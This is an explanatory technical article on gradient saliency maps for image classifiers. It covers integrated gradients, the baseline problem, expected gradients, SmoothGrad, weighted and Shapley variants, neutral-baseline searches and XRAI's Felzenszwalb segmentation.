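# Averaging over baselines and grouping pixels into regions in gradient saliency maps

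## Gradient saliency maps, integrated gradients and the baseline problem

A saliency map is a heatmap that shows how much each pixel in an image mattered to a neural network's classification of the image. Each pixel's colour represents its attribution, which is how much that pixel raised or lowered the network's output. Gradient saliency maps compute attributions by differentiating the output with respect to every pixel. People use them to debug classifiers, for instance to find out whether a model tells wolves from huskies by the animal or by the snow behind it, and in medicine to see which spots on a retinal photograph influenced a diagnosis.

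Gradient saliency maps have two well-known faults. They tend to be grainy, with high scores scattered over pixels that seem irrelevant. Also, integrated gradients (IG), a standard way of computing them, compares the image with a reference image called the baseline, and the choice of baseline is largely arbitrary. Researchers have tried to reduce the graininess by scoring whole regions of the image at once, and the arbitrariness by averaging over several baselines. It is hard to tell whether these changes make the maps reflect the model more accurately or only make them easier to look at.

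### From class scores to pixel gradients

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. Networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection have 1,000 classes. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Logits can be any number, and a final step called softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1 by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The softmax value for "goldfinch" can therefore rise just because the logit for another bird fell. For that reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed their saliency maps from the logits in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, which brought gradient saliency maps to modern image networks.

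Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values and the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the score. The gradient at a pixel is therefore the rate at which the class score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for all pixels. A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue), so they took the largest absolute derivative of the three. Pixels with large derivatives need the least change to move the score, and they expected these pixels to lie on the object.

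Gradient saliency maps are speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that this is because the derivative fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image. They added noise too faint for a person to see, then moved in small steps from the clean image to the noisy one. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely. Most image networks are built from ReLUs, units that output either zero or their input, so the derivative changes abruptly wherever a unit switches on or off, and ordinary training does nothing to smooth these changes.

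That makes the speckle look like an artefact, but Smilkov and colleagues left open the possibility that pixels scattered seemingly at random really are central to the network's decision. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still called it uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method. If some of the speckle is real, a method that removes it makes the map less accurate.

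Saturation is a worse problem for plain gradients than speckle. Once a network's score for "goldfinch" is near its maximum, a little more yellow barely changes it, so the gradient at the yellow pixels is close to zero even though the whole decision may depend on them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a one-feature example with the output 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034. A gradient map would therefore show the one feature responsible for the output as nearly irrelevant. Real networks behave similarly. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article by Pascal Sturmfels, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee in the journal Distill, plots the output of the ImageNet classifier Inception V4 as a photograph fades in from a baseline. The score for the correct class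 rises sharply while the picture is still faint and then hardly changes.

### Integrated gradients

If the gradient at the finished image is uninformative, one can look at the gradients on the way there. This is the idea of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They start from a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any information, usually an all-black image, blend it step by step into the actual image x, and add up the gradients along the way. For pixel i and network output F, the attribution is

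IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The blend is x′ + α(x − x′). At α = 0 it is the baseline and at α = 1 it is the image; with a black baseline, α = 0.3 is the photograph at 30 percent brightness. The fraction in square brackets is the gradient at pixel i for that blended image. Since α runs over an interval of length 1, the integral is the average of those gradients. The factor in front, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. An IG attribution is therefore this difference times the average gradient. In the saturated example the average gradient between 0 and 1 is 0.993, so the IG attribution reflects the feature's full effect on the output.

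The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ comes from the chain rule. When α increases slightly, each pixel changes in proportion to xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and the output changes by the sum, over all pixels, of the slope times the pixel's change. Adding up these output changes from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in output. The attributions of all pixels therefore sum to F(x) − F(x′), the output at the image minus the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

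Computers approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced blends. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to get within 5 percent of its value. By completeness, the attributions should add up to the difference in outputs, so a mismatch means m is too small.

A two-pixel image illustrates the calculation. Let 0 be black and 1 white, and let the output be the product x₁x₂, which is high only when both pixels are bright. The image is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), so both pixels have the value α at a fraction α of the way along the path. The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α and averages 1/2 over the path. Multiplying this average by the pixel's change of 1 gives x₁ an attribution of 1/2, and x₂ receives the same by symmetry. The attributions sum to 1, which matches the rise in output from 0 to 1. An approximation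 with four steps averages 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, giving each pixel 0.625. The total is then 1.25, which is 25% too high. It falls to 1.05 with twenty steps and 1.01 with a hundred.

Completeness is a fairly weak constraint because it fixes only the sum of the attributions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that an image with d features has d unknown attributions and one prediction to constrain them, which leaves infinitely many solutions. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced IG, give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). IG assigns the entire output to x₁, since x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. A rule from economics, which switches the features on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, assigns 1/2 to each. Both results satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan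 and colleagues found the choice between them "somewhat subjective".

### Grain

Integration fixes saturation but leaves much of the speckle. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trace the speckle to the straight path from baseline to image. Along that path, the outline of an animal and the finest texture of the grass fade in at the same rate. Networks are very sensitive to fine texture, so the faint images early in the path produce erratic gradients, which IG adds to the total. The resulting map has high scores in odd places, such as parts of the green background in the Distill article's IG map for a correctly classified goldfinch.

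How grainy a map looks also depends partly on how the researcher draws it. A few pixels usually have far larger values than the rest. Smilkov and colleagues found that without a cap on these outliers, at about the 99th percentile, a map can come out almost entirely black. They also noticed that multiplying gradients by pixel values, as IG with a black baseline does, tends to produce simpler and sharper pictures, and that some of this sharpness may come from the photograph itself. An edge in the image can appear in the map even where the gradients have none.

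### Blindness to the baseline colour

The same multiplication causes the second fault. Where a pixel has the same value as the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, so its attribution is zero however the network uses it. With a black baseline, this happens to every black pixel. The Distill article shows a killer whale that Inception V4 recognises with high confidence, but the IG map leaves the black parts of the whale unmarked. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, show the same effect on a black beetle, where the scores fall on the bright background instead. The multiplication also scales down the attributions of dark pixels, in proportion to their small difference from black. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) still lists "baseline blindness" in dark regions among the standard defects of the black baseline.

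A second two-pixel network has the output (1 − x₁)x₂, which is highest when the first pixel is black and the second is white, making it a crude detector of dark things on bright backgrounds. The image is (0, 1), with output 1. With a black baseline, only the second pixel changes between the baseline and the image, so it gets an attribution of 1 and the first pixel gets 0. A white baseline reverses these attributions because only the first pixel changes. The output at both baselines is 0, and both sets of attributions satisfy completeness. The output depends on both pixels, but the choice of baseline determines which one appears on the map.

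Any other single colour has the same defect for objects of that colour. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tried several baselines with a variant of IG on two networks, EVA-02 and ResNet101. Replacing black with another constant colour barely changed most of the average scores. This is some evidence that black is no worse than other colours overall, but an average over many images can stay the same while the blind spot moves from black objects to grey or white ones. Random noise made more of a difference, and its effect varied between the networks. A baseline of uniform noise cut the overlap between map and object by 31 percent on EVA-02 but produced the best overlap of all the baselines on ResNet101, which suggests that one baseline may not suit every model.

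### What it means for a pixel to be missing

The choice of baseline colour raises a conceptual difficulty that the literature calls missingness. IG descends from a branch of game theory that divides a group's earnings among its members by considering what the group would earn without them. This approach assumes that members can be left out of the group, but a pixel cannot be left out of an image, because the network requires a number in every position and any number means something.

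*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* illustrates this with a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A blood sugar of 0 is fatal, so it does not represent "no information", although it looks like a natural choice and all-zero baselines are common. If a patient had a reading of 0, IG with that baseline would give blood sugar no importance in the model's prediction of danger.

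Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a good baseline should have a score near zero, so that the attributions account for roughly the whole output, and should carry no signal of its own. They chose black because it scored near zero in their tests and looks empty to people. They concede that an image of pure noise would also qualify, and add that black may give cleaner visualisations of edges, though that is an argument about how the maps look. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) objects that black or grey patches look empty to people but still carry information for a network, because what counts as an empty image for a network depends on its training data.

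One defence of the blindness is that a method should assign no attribution to absent features, so if black means absent, black pixels should get none. Sarpong and Commey go further and regard dependence on the baseline as correct behaviour, provided researchers state which baseline they used and do not present the resulting map as the only true one. On this view, the maps produced with black and white baselines in the two-pixel example are answers to different questions. The logic is sound, but it helps less than it seems to, because someone who asks why the network classified an image as a killer whale rarely means to ask for a comparison with a black rectangle.

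### Faithful maps and convincing maps

Looking at the maps cannot settle these questions, even if a map that covers the whale neatly seems right and one that misses its black parts seems wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. Human judgement can only measure plausibility, because people who already knew how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation. The worst case is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, because its user has no reason to doubt it. Their example is a judge who relies on such an explanation when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

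The Distill article builds such a case with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The experimenters changed the top left corner of every image so that its brightness encoded the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these images scored above 99 percent, and removing the corner patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. A simple edge detector with some blurring, which does not use the network at all, produced a map that traced the strokes of the digit and looked just as a person would expect. A version of IG averaged over many baselines produced a map that looked worse but correctly showed the network's reliance on the corner. Ordinary IG with a black baseline would give the patch a score of exactly zero on an image of a 0, because the patch there is also black.

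Real photographs have no planted patch, and no one knows the right map in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore found no empirical test that could distinguish a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method, and argued from axioms such as completeness instead. Later researchers mostly use indirect measures, each with its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation simplifies the model, so some inputs will always expose a gap between the two. They argue that it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, and on which models and inputs, than whether it is faithful at all.

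Averaging over baselines changes what IG compares the image with. It computes attributions from many baselines and takes the mean, so a pixel that matches one baseline will differ from others. Expected gradients usually uses other images from the training data as baselines. In the dark-object example, averaging the attributions from the black and white baselines gives each pixel 1/2. Grouping, as in Google's XRAI, works on the finished attributions. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels without using the classifier, and ranks each patch by its attribution relative to its area. Scattered high and low scores within a patch then tend to cancel. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that this gives a more reliable signal than single pixels do, whereas Sarpong and Commey describe XRAI as a layer on top of IG that makes the result easier for people to read without changing the underlying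 attribution.

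## How attributions are averaged over several baselines

Averaging IG over several baselines still requires choosing the baselines, and the choice matters because IG's results can change a lot with the baseline. Kim and colleagues ran IG on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and scored the maps with a measure that combines an insertion and a deletion test. The score was 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with an image of the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* found much smaller differences between constant colours, but it used a variant of IG and other networks, so the size of the effect probably depends on the method and the network.

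### Which baselines to average

The smallest useful set is a black image and a white one. No pixel can match both, but a pixel's attributions from the two baselines can still cancel. If the output rises linearly with brightness, a mid-grey pixel counts as an increase from black and an equal decrease from white, so its average attribution is zero. For a linear model, averaging over black and white gives exactly the same map as a single mid-grey baseline, so it misses mid-grey pixels just as a black baseline misses black ones. Deep networks are not linear, so the cancellation need not be complete. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* raises a different objection, that it is unclear which colours to average over and why.

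Other baselines are computed from the photograph itself. The maximum-distance baseline sets every pixel to the valid value farthest from its actual one, so dark pixels become white and bright ones black. Every pixel then differs from its baseline, but the result is a harsh negative of the photograph with the outline of the whale still visible, so it hardly represents missing information. A blurred copy treats a missing pixel as the average of its surroundings. It gives little attribution to smooth areas such as clear sky, where the blurred pixel is almost identical to the original and xᵢ − x′ᵢ is close to zero. The attributions go to edges and texture instead.

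Uniform noise treats a missing pixel as one that could have any brightness, whatever its neighbours look like. A single noise image still has randomly scattered blind spots, because between 2 and 4 percent of its values will fall within five brightness levels, out of 256, of the values they replace. The blind spots differ from one noise image to the next, so they fade as more images are averaged. The Distill article describes averaging as most natural for this baseline, because one can draw more samples from the same distribution. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* uses Gaussian noise, with either a single noise image or an average over sixteen. Its method needs no data, so it is useful to people who have a trained network but not its training images.

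The remaining option is to draw baselines from the training images. Missing pixels then take values from real photographs, and neighbouring pixels stay consistent with each other, unlike in noise. The blends along the path are less natural. For example, the midpoint between a goldfinch and a bus is a double exposure of the two, which is unlike anything in the training data. A user with a particular contrast in mind can also draw baselines from only a subset of the training data. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, cite a case from particle physics where averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than an all-zero baseline.

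The usual reason for averaging over baselines is that it lowers the chance that one baseline dominates the attribution (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021, *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*). Neither this argument nor experiments have settled which distribution to use. Different tests can also rank the same baseline differently. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* tried twelve baselines on the EVA-02 network, and one made by shuffling windows of the photograph had the best score on an insertion test and the worst on a deletion test.

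### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, turned averaging over a distribution of baselines into a practical method called expected gradients (EG). EG starts from the mean of the IG attributions over all baselines x′ in a distribution D, weighted by how likely each baseline is. Computing this mean directly would require an integral for every baseline and then a second integral over the baselines.

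The two integrals collapse into one average. IG already averages the gradient over positions on the path, so averaging it over random baselines gives an average over two random choices, the baseline and the position:

EGᵢ(x) = E [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ], with x′ drawn from D and α drawn uniformly from 0 to 1

E stands for the expected value, the mean over infinitely many draws. To estimate it from k draws:

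1. Pick a baseline x′ at random from D, for instance a random training image.
2. Pick a random α between 0 and 1 and form the blend x′ + α(x − x′).
3. Run the network on the blend and compute the gradient at every pixel.
4. Multiply each pixel's gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
5. Repeat k times and average the results for each pixel.

The dark-object network from the previous section, with output (1 − x₁)x₂ and image (0, 1), can illustrate this with uniform noise as the baselines. If the first draw gives the baseline (0.6, 0.2) and α = 0.25, the blend is (0.45, 0.4). The derivative with respect to x₁ is −x₂, or −0.4, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is 1 − x₁, or 0.55. Multiplying them by the differences from the baseline, −0.6 and 0.8, gives 0.24 and 0.44. If the second draw is (0.1, 0.5) with α = 0.8, it gives 0.09 and 0.49, and the averages so far are 0.165 and 0.465. Two draws are too few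 to show that EG gives the pixels equal attributions, but over many draws both averages approach 0.375, which matches the pixels' equal importance to this output.

For each baseline, completeness means that the IG attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), so the averaged attributions sum to F(x) minus the average of F(x′). In the example, the image has output 1 and the noise images have an average output of 0.25, so the attributions sum to 0.75. The noise images' average output is above zero because uniform noise sometimes puts a dark pixel next to a bright one. With the black and white baselines, the attributions summed to 1 because the output at both is zero.

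When the baselines are training images, the attributions sum to the image's score minus the average score over the training set. A good classifier trained on 1,000 equally common classes gives "goldfinch" an average softmax score of roughly 0.001, so the attributions account for almost the whole score. A model that separates diseased from healthy retinas, trained on equal numbers of each, has an average score of about 0.5. If it gives a scan 0.95, the attributions sum to only about 0.45. They explain why the scan scored higher than average, and baselines that closely resemble the scan contribute almost nothing to them.

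*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) makes the same point about bank forecasts, using EG under the name Gradient SHAP. If the baseline distribution contains only the inputs of an earlier forecast, the method reduces to a randomly sampled version of IG and explains why the later forecast differs from the earlier one. With a broader distribution, it explains the difference from an average forecast, which may not be the comparison the bank wanted. Averaging reduces the influence of any single baseline, but a single baseline is better for making a specific comparison.

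### The cost of sampling

With IG, ten baselines at 100 steps each would take 1,000 gradient computations, whereas EG computes only one gradient per baseline. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which replaces the straight path with one that follows causal relations between features, explains why one gradient per baseline works well on a straight path. Each pixel changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ along that path, so a single position gives the rate exactly. On a curved path, the rate has to be estimated from neighbouring points, so it is better to use more of the available gradient computations on each path. The gradient still varies along a straight path, and the result varies between baselines, but drawing a new baseline for each gradient averages out both kinds of variation.

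Even so, EG converges more slowly than IG. The Distill article used 500 samples for each and found that the sum of the attributions came closer to the completeness total with IG. IG converges faster because it takes evenly spaced points on one path, which makes its error inversely proportional to the number of points. The error of random sampling shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. In the earlier example with output x₁x₂, a hundred even steps left an error of 1 percent, while a hundred random positions on the same path would typically leave about 6 percent. The article calls it subjective whether avoiding colour blindness justifies the slower convergence.

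Checking convergence is also harder, because the average baseline output is an estimate. Computing a full path for every baseline, as *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* does, keeps the check exact. The attributions should then sum to the output at the image minus the mean output of the baselines used, apart from the error of the path sums. With one random point per baseline, a mismatch may be due only to random sampling.

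*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) avoids the random sampling by drawing baselines only from the straight line between a starting baseline and the image. The attribution for a baseline at position t on this line uses only the gradients beyond t, so the gradient at position α counts for every baseline before α. If the baselines are spread evenly, the average is IG with each gradient weighted by α. A single sum over evenly spaced points can compute this average, and the error again shrinks in proportion to the number of steps. The weighting also reduces the variance from noisy gradients to a third.

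A black pixel stays black all along a path that starts from a black image, so the weighted version of IG still gives it no attribution. The weighted version also loses much of IG's usefulness against saturation, because it gives little weight to the early part of the path, where a saturated network's output rises most. For the saturated function 1 − e^(−5x), IG gives an attribution of 0.993, while the weighted version gives 0.19. This smaller total still satisfies completeness, because the baselines already have a high average output.

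Erion and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on undesirable attributions, such as very different attributions for neighbouring pixels. Slow convergence hardly matters for this use, because training computes gradients over thousands of small batches and the errors of individual estimates average out. They found that one baseline per image was enough at each step, and took it from the same batch to avoid loading extra data. The penalty made the maps smoother by changing the network, which avoids the risk that smoothing the maps themselves would hide real noise in the model. However, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, fell from 93 to 85 percent. To draw maps of a trained network, they used 100 samples per image.

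### Gaussian baselines and SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad is an older way of averaging that needs no baseline. It adds random noise to the image, computes the gradients, repeats this with new noise and averages the maps. The Distill article shows that SmoothGrad closely resembles EG when the baselines are noisy copies of the image.

Let the baseline be x′ = x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with mean zero. Then x − x′ = −ε, and the blend is

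x′ + α(x − x′) = x + ε − αε = x + (1 − α)ε

This is the original image with a weaker dose of the same noise. Putting both into the formula for EG gives

EGᵢ(x) = E [ −εᵢ × ∂F(x + (1 − α)ε) / ∂xᵢ ]

SmoothGrad, in the version that multiplies gradients by pixel values, computes

SGᵢ(x) = E [ (xᵢ + εᵢ) × ∂F(x + ε) / ∂xᵢ ]

Both average gradients over noisy copies of the image. They differ in where they take the gradient: EG uses every noise level between none and full strength, whereas SmoothGrad always uses full strength, which corresponds to α = 0. They also differ in the multiplier, which is only the noise in EG but the whole noisy pixel in SmoothGrad. (The article writes the EG multiplier without the minus sign. This reverses the sign of every attribution but does not show in its figures, which plot absolute values.)

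Although the formulas are similar, their different multipliers can produce very different attributions. In a linear model where pixel i has weight wᵢ, the gradient for that pixel is always wᵢ. SmoothGrad then gives wᵢxᵢ, the pixel's full contribution to the score, while EG gives zero for every pixel because the noise averages to zero. Completeness requires EG's attributions to sum to zero here, since the noise does not change a linear model's average output. With these baselines, EG explains how much the noise lowers the network's score on average. Weak noise may lower it very little, even for a confident prediction.

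The Distill article also uses the connection to suggest why SmoothGrad's maps are smooth. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph have similar values, so a network that has used one pixel gets little more information from the next. Independent noise breaks this redundancy, so the network can no longer rely on one pixel out of a group, and importance spreads over all of them. If this is right, the smoothness comes partly from adding noise to the input, and a smooth map need not mean that the network used all those pixels in the original photograph.

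### Giving better baselines more weight

EG gives equal weight to every baseline drawn from the distribution. In *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that some baselines suit an image better than others, and that equal weights let noisy maps degrade the average. Their method, Weighted IG, uses six baselines: black, white, the median colour of the image, the average colour of its four corners and two images of uniform noise. It computes an IG map for each and gives more weight to maps that rank the pixels the network depends on near the top.

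To measure this, Tran and colleagues define a fitness score D_α. They rank the pixels by their attribution for a given baseline, then cover them with a neutral value, starting with the highest-ranked. D_α is the number of pixels they must cover before the network's score falls to a fraction α of its original value. (This α is unrelated to the position on the path.) They use α = 0.5, partly by analogy with toxicology, where the standard measure of a poison's toxicity is the dose that kills half the animals. A low D_α means that the pixels IG ranked highest with that baseline are influential.

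Covering the pixels one by one would take far too long, so the method finds D_α by binary search. It covers half of the pixels and checks the score. If the score has fallen below the target, it tries a quarter, otherwise three quarters, and it keeps halving the interval until the score is close enough. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels this takes at most about 16 runs of the network per baseline. The search relies on the score falling steadily as more pixels disappear, which real networks do not guarantee. (The printed pseudocode has two branches swapped, and would cover more pixels when the score is already too low.)

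Each baseline then gets a weight proportional to 1/D_α. If D_α is 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 pixels for three baselines, their weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The attributions sum to the output at the image minus the weighted average of the baseline outputs. Because the weights depend on the image, two photographs may have different mixtures of baselines, which makes their attributions harder to compare.

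Because of the extra runs, weighted IG took 3.45 seconds per image, about 5.7 times as long as the 0.60 seconds for equal weights. Tran and colleagues also tried dropping baselines whose weight was below a quarter of the average. This left the quality scores almost unchanged, which suggests that those baselines contributed little, but it saved no time because the method must compute a baseline's map before it can rule that baseline out.

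The method assumes that a baseline with a lower D_α puts more of its attribution on the pixels that matter to the network. Nobody knows which pixels those are, so Tran and colleagues used outlines that people had drawn around the objects. On average across images, baselines with better fitness put more attribution inside the outlines on all seven networks they tried, with small exceptions on two. This supports the assumption only as far as the networks rely on the object. If a network relies on the background instead, a baseline that makes IG highlight the background would rightly get a low D_α too. The fitness score is also a small deletion test, so the method's good deletion scores are weaker evidence than they look.

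### Shapley Integrated Gradients

Liu and colleagues proposed Shapley Integrated Gradients in 2023. It chooses its set of baselines using the Shapley value, a rule from economics that averages a feature's contribution over the orders in which features can be switched on. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes how to apply this rule to a model with a single baseline. Features in a chosen group, or coalition, keep their actual values and all others take their baseline values, so each coalition corresponds to a partly switched-on image. Liu and colleagues use such images as baselines for IG.

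In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), IG attributes the entire output to x₁ when the baseline is (0, 0). It attributes everything to x₂ when the baseline is (1, 0), where x₁ already has its input value, and everything to x₁ when the baseline is (0, 3). The average over these three baselines is 2/3 for x₁ and 1/3 for x₂, which is closer to the equal split that the Shapley value gives.

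A photograph has too many coalitions to try them all, since each added pixel doubles their number. Martino and Tschiatschek describe the method as building its set by proportional sampling, to approximate the coalitions better than a single baseline could. The sampled set reproduces only part of the Shapley calculation. The user must also still choose a value for the pixels outside each coalition, which is the original baseline problem.

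The Shapley value has its own version of EG, which *The many Shapley values for model explanation* calls Random Baseline Shapley. It averages the single-baseline attributions over a distribution of baselines, so it requires choosing a distribution, as EG does.

### Looking for one neutral baseline

Some researchers would rather find the right baseline than average over many questionable ones. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that a baseline should be neutral for the network, whatever it looks like to a person. A two-class classifier is neutral at its decision boundary, where it gives each class a probability of 0.5. The baseline should also lie among realistic data, because the network is poorly trained elsewhere. It should be the boundary point closest to the input, because a path from a distant point may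 cross the boundary several times and mix the gradients from these crossings in the total.

The Informed Baseline Search algorithm starts from a data point and checks which class the network predicts. It then moves the point towards a randomly chosen example of the other class, by a step proportional to the prediction's distance from 0.5. If the point crosses the boundary, the next step goes back towards an example of the first class. The steps shrink until the prediction reaches 0.5. Repeating the search produces many boundary points, and the user picks the one closest to the input.

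In the dark-object example, if the output is the probability of a dark object, the closest boundary point to the image (0, 1) is about (0.29, 0.71). IG from this baseline gives each pixel 0.25, so both appear in the saliency map. The attributions sum to 0.5, which is how far the network's probability is above an even guess.

Morasso and colleagues tested the search on four synthetic datasets, three with two or three features and one of simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels carried information. On the two-feature data, it found the same boundary as SplineCAM, an exact method that works only in two dimensions. With the closest boundary point as the baseline, all IG attributions were positive, whereas baselines farther away gave mixed signs. They count this as an advantage because it makes the attributions easier to interpret, but it follows largely from the geometry. The shortest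 line from the boundary to the input meets the boundary at a right angle, so it points in the same direction as the gradient there, and the two factors that IG multiplies have the same sign. All-positive attributions therefore confirm that the search found a nearby boundary point but do not show that the map is correct.

The approach may be harder to use on photographs. Changes too small to see are often enough to move an image across a network's decision boundary, so the closest boundary point can be nearly identical to the original. IG's attributions would then reflect the effect of an invisible change. Requiring realistic baselines is meant to prevent this, but it conflicts with choosing the closest one. Morasso and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only IG, and only on synthetic data.

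With more than two classes, the counterpart of a 50–50 prediction gives every class the same probability. This prediction has the highest possible entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* proposed defining an "uninformative" baseline as one that produces this prediction. FRInGe (Fisher–Rao Integrated Gradients) builds on this idea. It chooses a baseline prediction rather than a baseline image, then changes the photograph until the network's output approaches that prediction.

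FRInGe first sets a route for the prediction. The probabilities of all classes sum to 1, so their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1. The shortest route between two predictions is the arc between their points. For 1,000 classes, a completely certain prediction and a completely even one are about 88 degrees apart. FRInGe divides the arc into waypoints. Starting from the photograph, it then changes the pixels in small steps so that the prediction follows the waypoints. It limits how far the pixels and the prediction can move in each step, and penalises changes that make the image rough. Finally, it multiplies each gradient along the sequence of images by the change in the pixel, adds up the results, and reverses the sign because the path started at the photograph.

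Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods, including EG, on six ImageNet networks. FRInGe had the best average on five of the six networks in an insertion test that also measures whether the size of the attributions matches the change in confidence. On ordinary insertion and deletion tests, which use only the ranking of the pixels, BlurIG did best among the existing methods. The tests may have favoured BlurIG because they removed information by blurring, and BlurIG's path also blurs the image step by step.

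It is not clear how much of FRInGe's success comes from the neutral reference. When Martino and Tschiatschek switched off the smoothness penalties, insertion scores fell on all six networks and speckle appeared in the images along the path. Some of the improvement therefore comes from a preference for smooth images, which is unrelated to what is uninformative to the network. The path may also stop before the class probabilities are equal, in which case the attributions explain the difference from the stopping point. FRInGe-B, a version that needs less computation, distinguishes only the predicted class from all the others. It did better than the full method on ordinary insertion and deletion on five of the networks, so tracking all 1,000 probabilities may not be worth the extra computation for those metrics.

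### Fixing the baseline by the input alone

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that the natural baseline for an image is a black picture, because pixel values start from zero. The baseline output is then whatever the network outputs for that picture, and they reject the idea that it should be neutral. They compare the baseline to the reference point against which a car's speed is measured, without which the speed has no meaning.

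Cui and Fan's main example is DETR, a network that finds objects in a photograph and outputs a class and a bounding box for each. DETR produces boxes and class scores even for a black image. Its outputs therefore have no obvious neutral value for a baseline to match, and the advice to look for a baseline with a score near zero doesn't work. Cui and Fan think this advice seemed to work only because softmax pushes most class scores close to zero anyway. They also allow any other image as the baseline, provided the user reads the attributions as explaining the difference between two outputs by the difference between two images.

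Cui and Fan judge the results by attribution error, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in output. On 1,194 photographs, their version of IG had an error of 0.27 in the class probability when it attributed the output to features from DETR's first stage, and 0.03 with features from a later stage. ODAM, a method that uses a single gradient, had an error of 0.98. They concede that the comparison is not strictly fair, because ODAM has a different implicit baseline.

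The argument is convincing about how to read an IG map, and it applies equally to EG, where the second output is an average. But it does not show that black is the right baseline. Pixel values could just as well run from 0 for white to 1 for black, which would make a white picture the natural zero. Attribution error cannot be used to choose the baseline either, because it only tests completeness, which IG satisfies for every baseline given enough steps.

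## How XRAI and related methods score regions instead of pixels

Kapishnikov and colleagues rank regions of an image by attribution per unit of area. They combine IG attributions, which depend on the classifier, with an independently computed segmentation, which depends only on the colours in the photograph.

### Cutting the image into segments

XRAI uses a segmentation algorithm that Pedro Felzenszwalb and Daniel Huttenlocher published in 2004. The algorithm links each pixel to its neighbours and weights each link by the difference in colour between the two pixels. Each pixel starts as its own segment. The algorithm then goes through the links from the smallest difference to the largest. It merges the two segments on either side of a link if the link's difference is no larger than the largest difference among the links used to form each segment, plus an allowance.

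The allowance is a constant k, called the scale, divided by the number of pixels in the segment. Small segments therefore merge more easily than large ones, which merge only across weak edges. For a segment of 100 pixels, the allowance is half a brightness level (out of 256) at k = 50 and 12 levels at k = 1,200. A higher k gives fewer and larger segments, but the user cannot set their size directly. Segment size can vary greatly with local contrast, according to the documentation of scikit-image 0.17.2, the image-processing library that XRAI uses. For example, a clear sky may form one large segment while the foliage below it breaks into hundreds.

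Kapishnikov and colleagues segment the image six times, with k at 50, 100, 150, 250, 500 and 1,200, so that the attributions do not depend on one setting of k. Each run divides up the whole image, so the segments from all six runs overlap and together cover it about six times. A goldfinch's beak might be its own segment at k = 50 and part of a segment covering the whole bird at k = 1,200.

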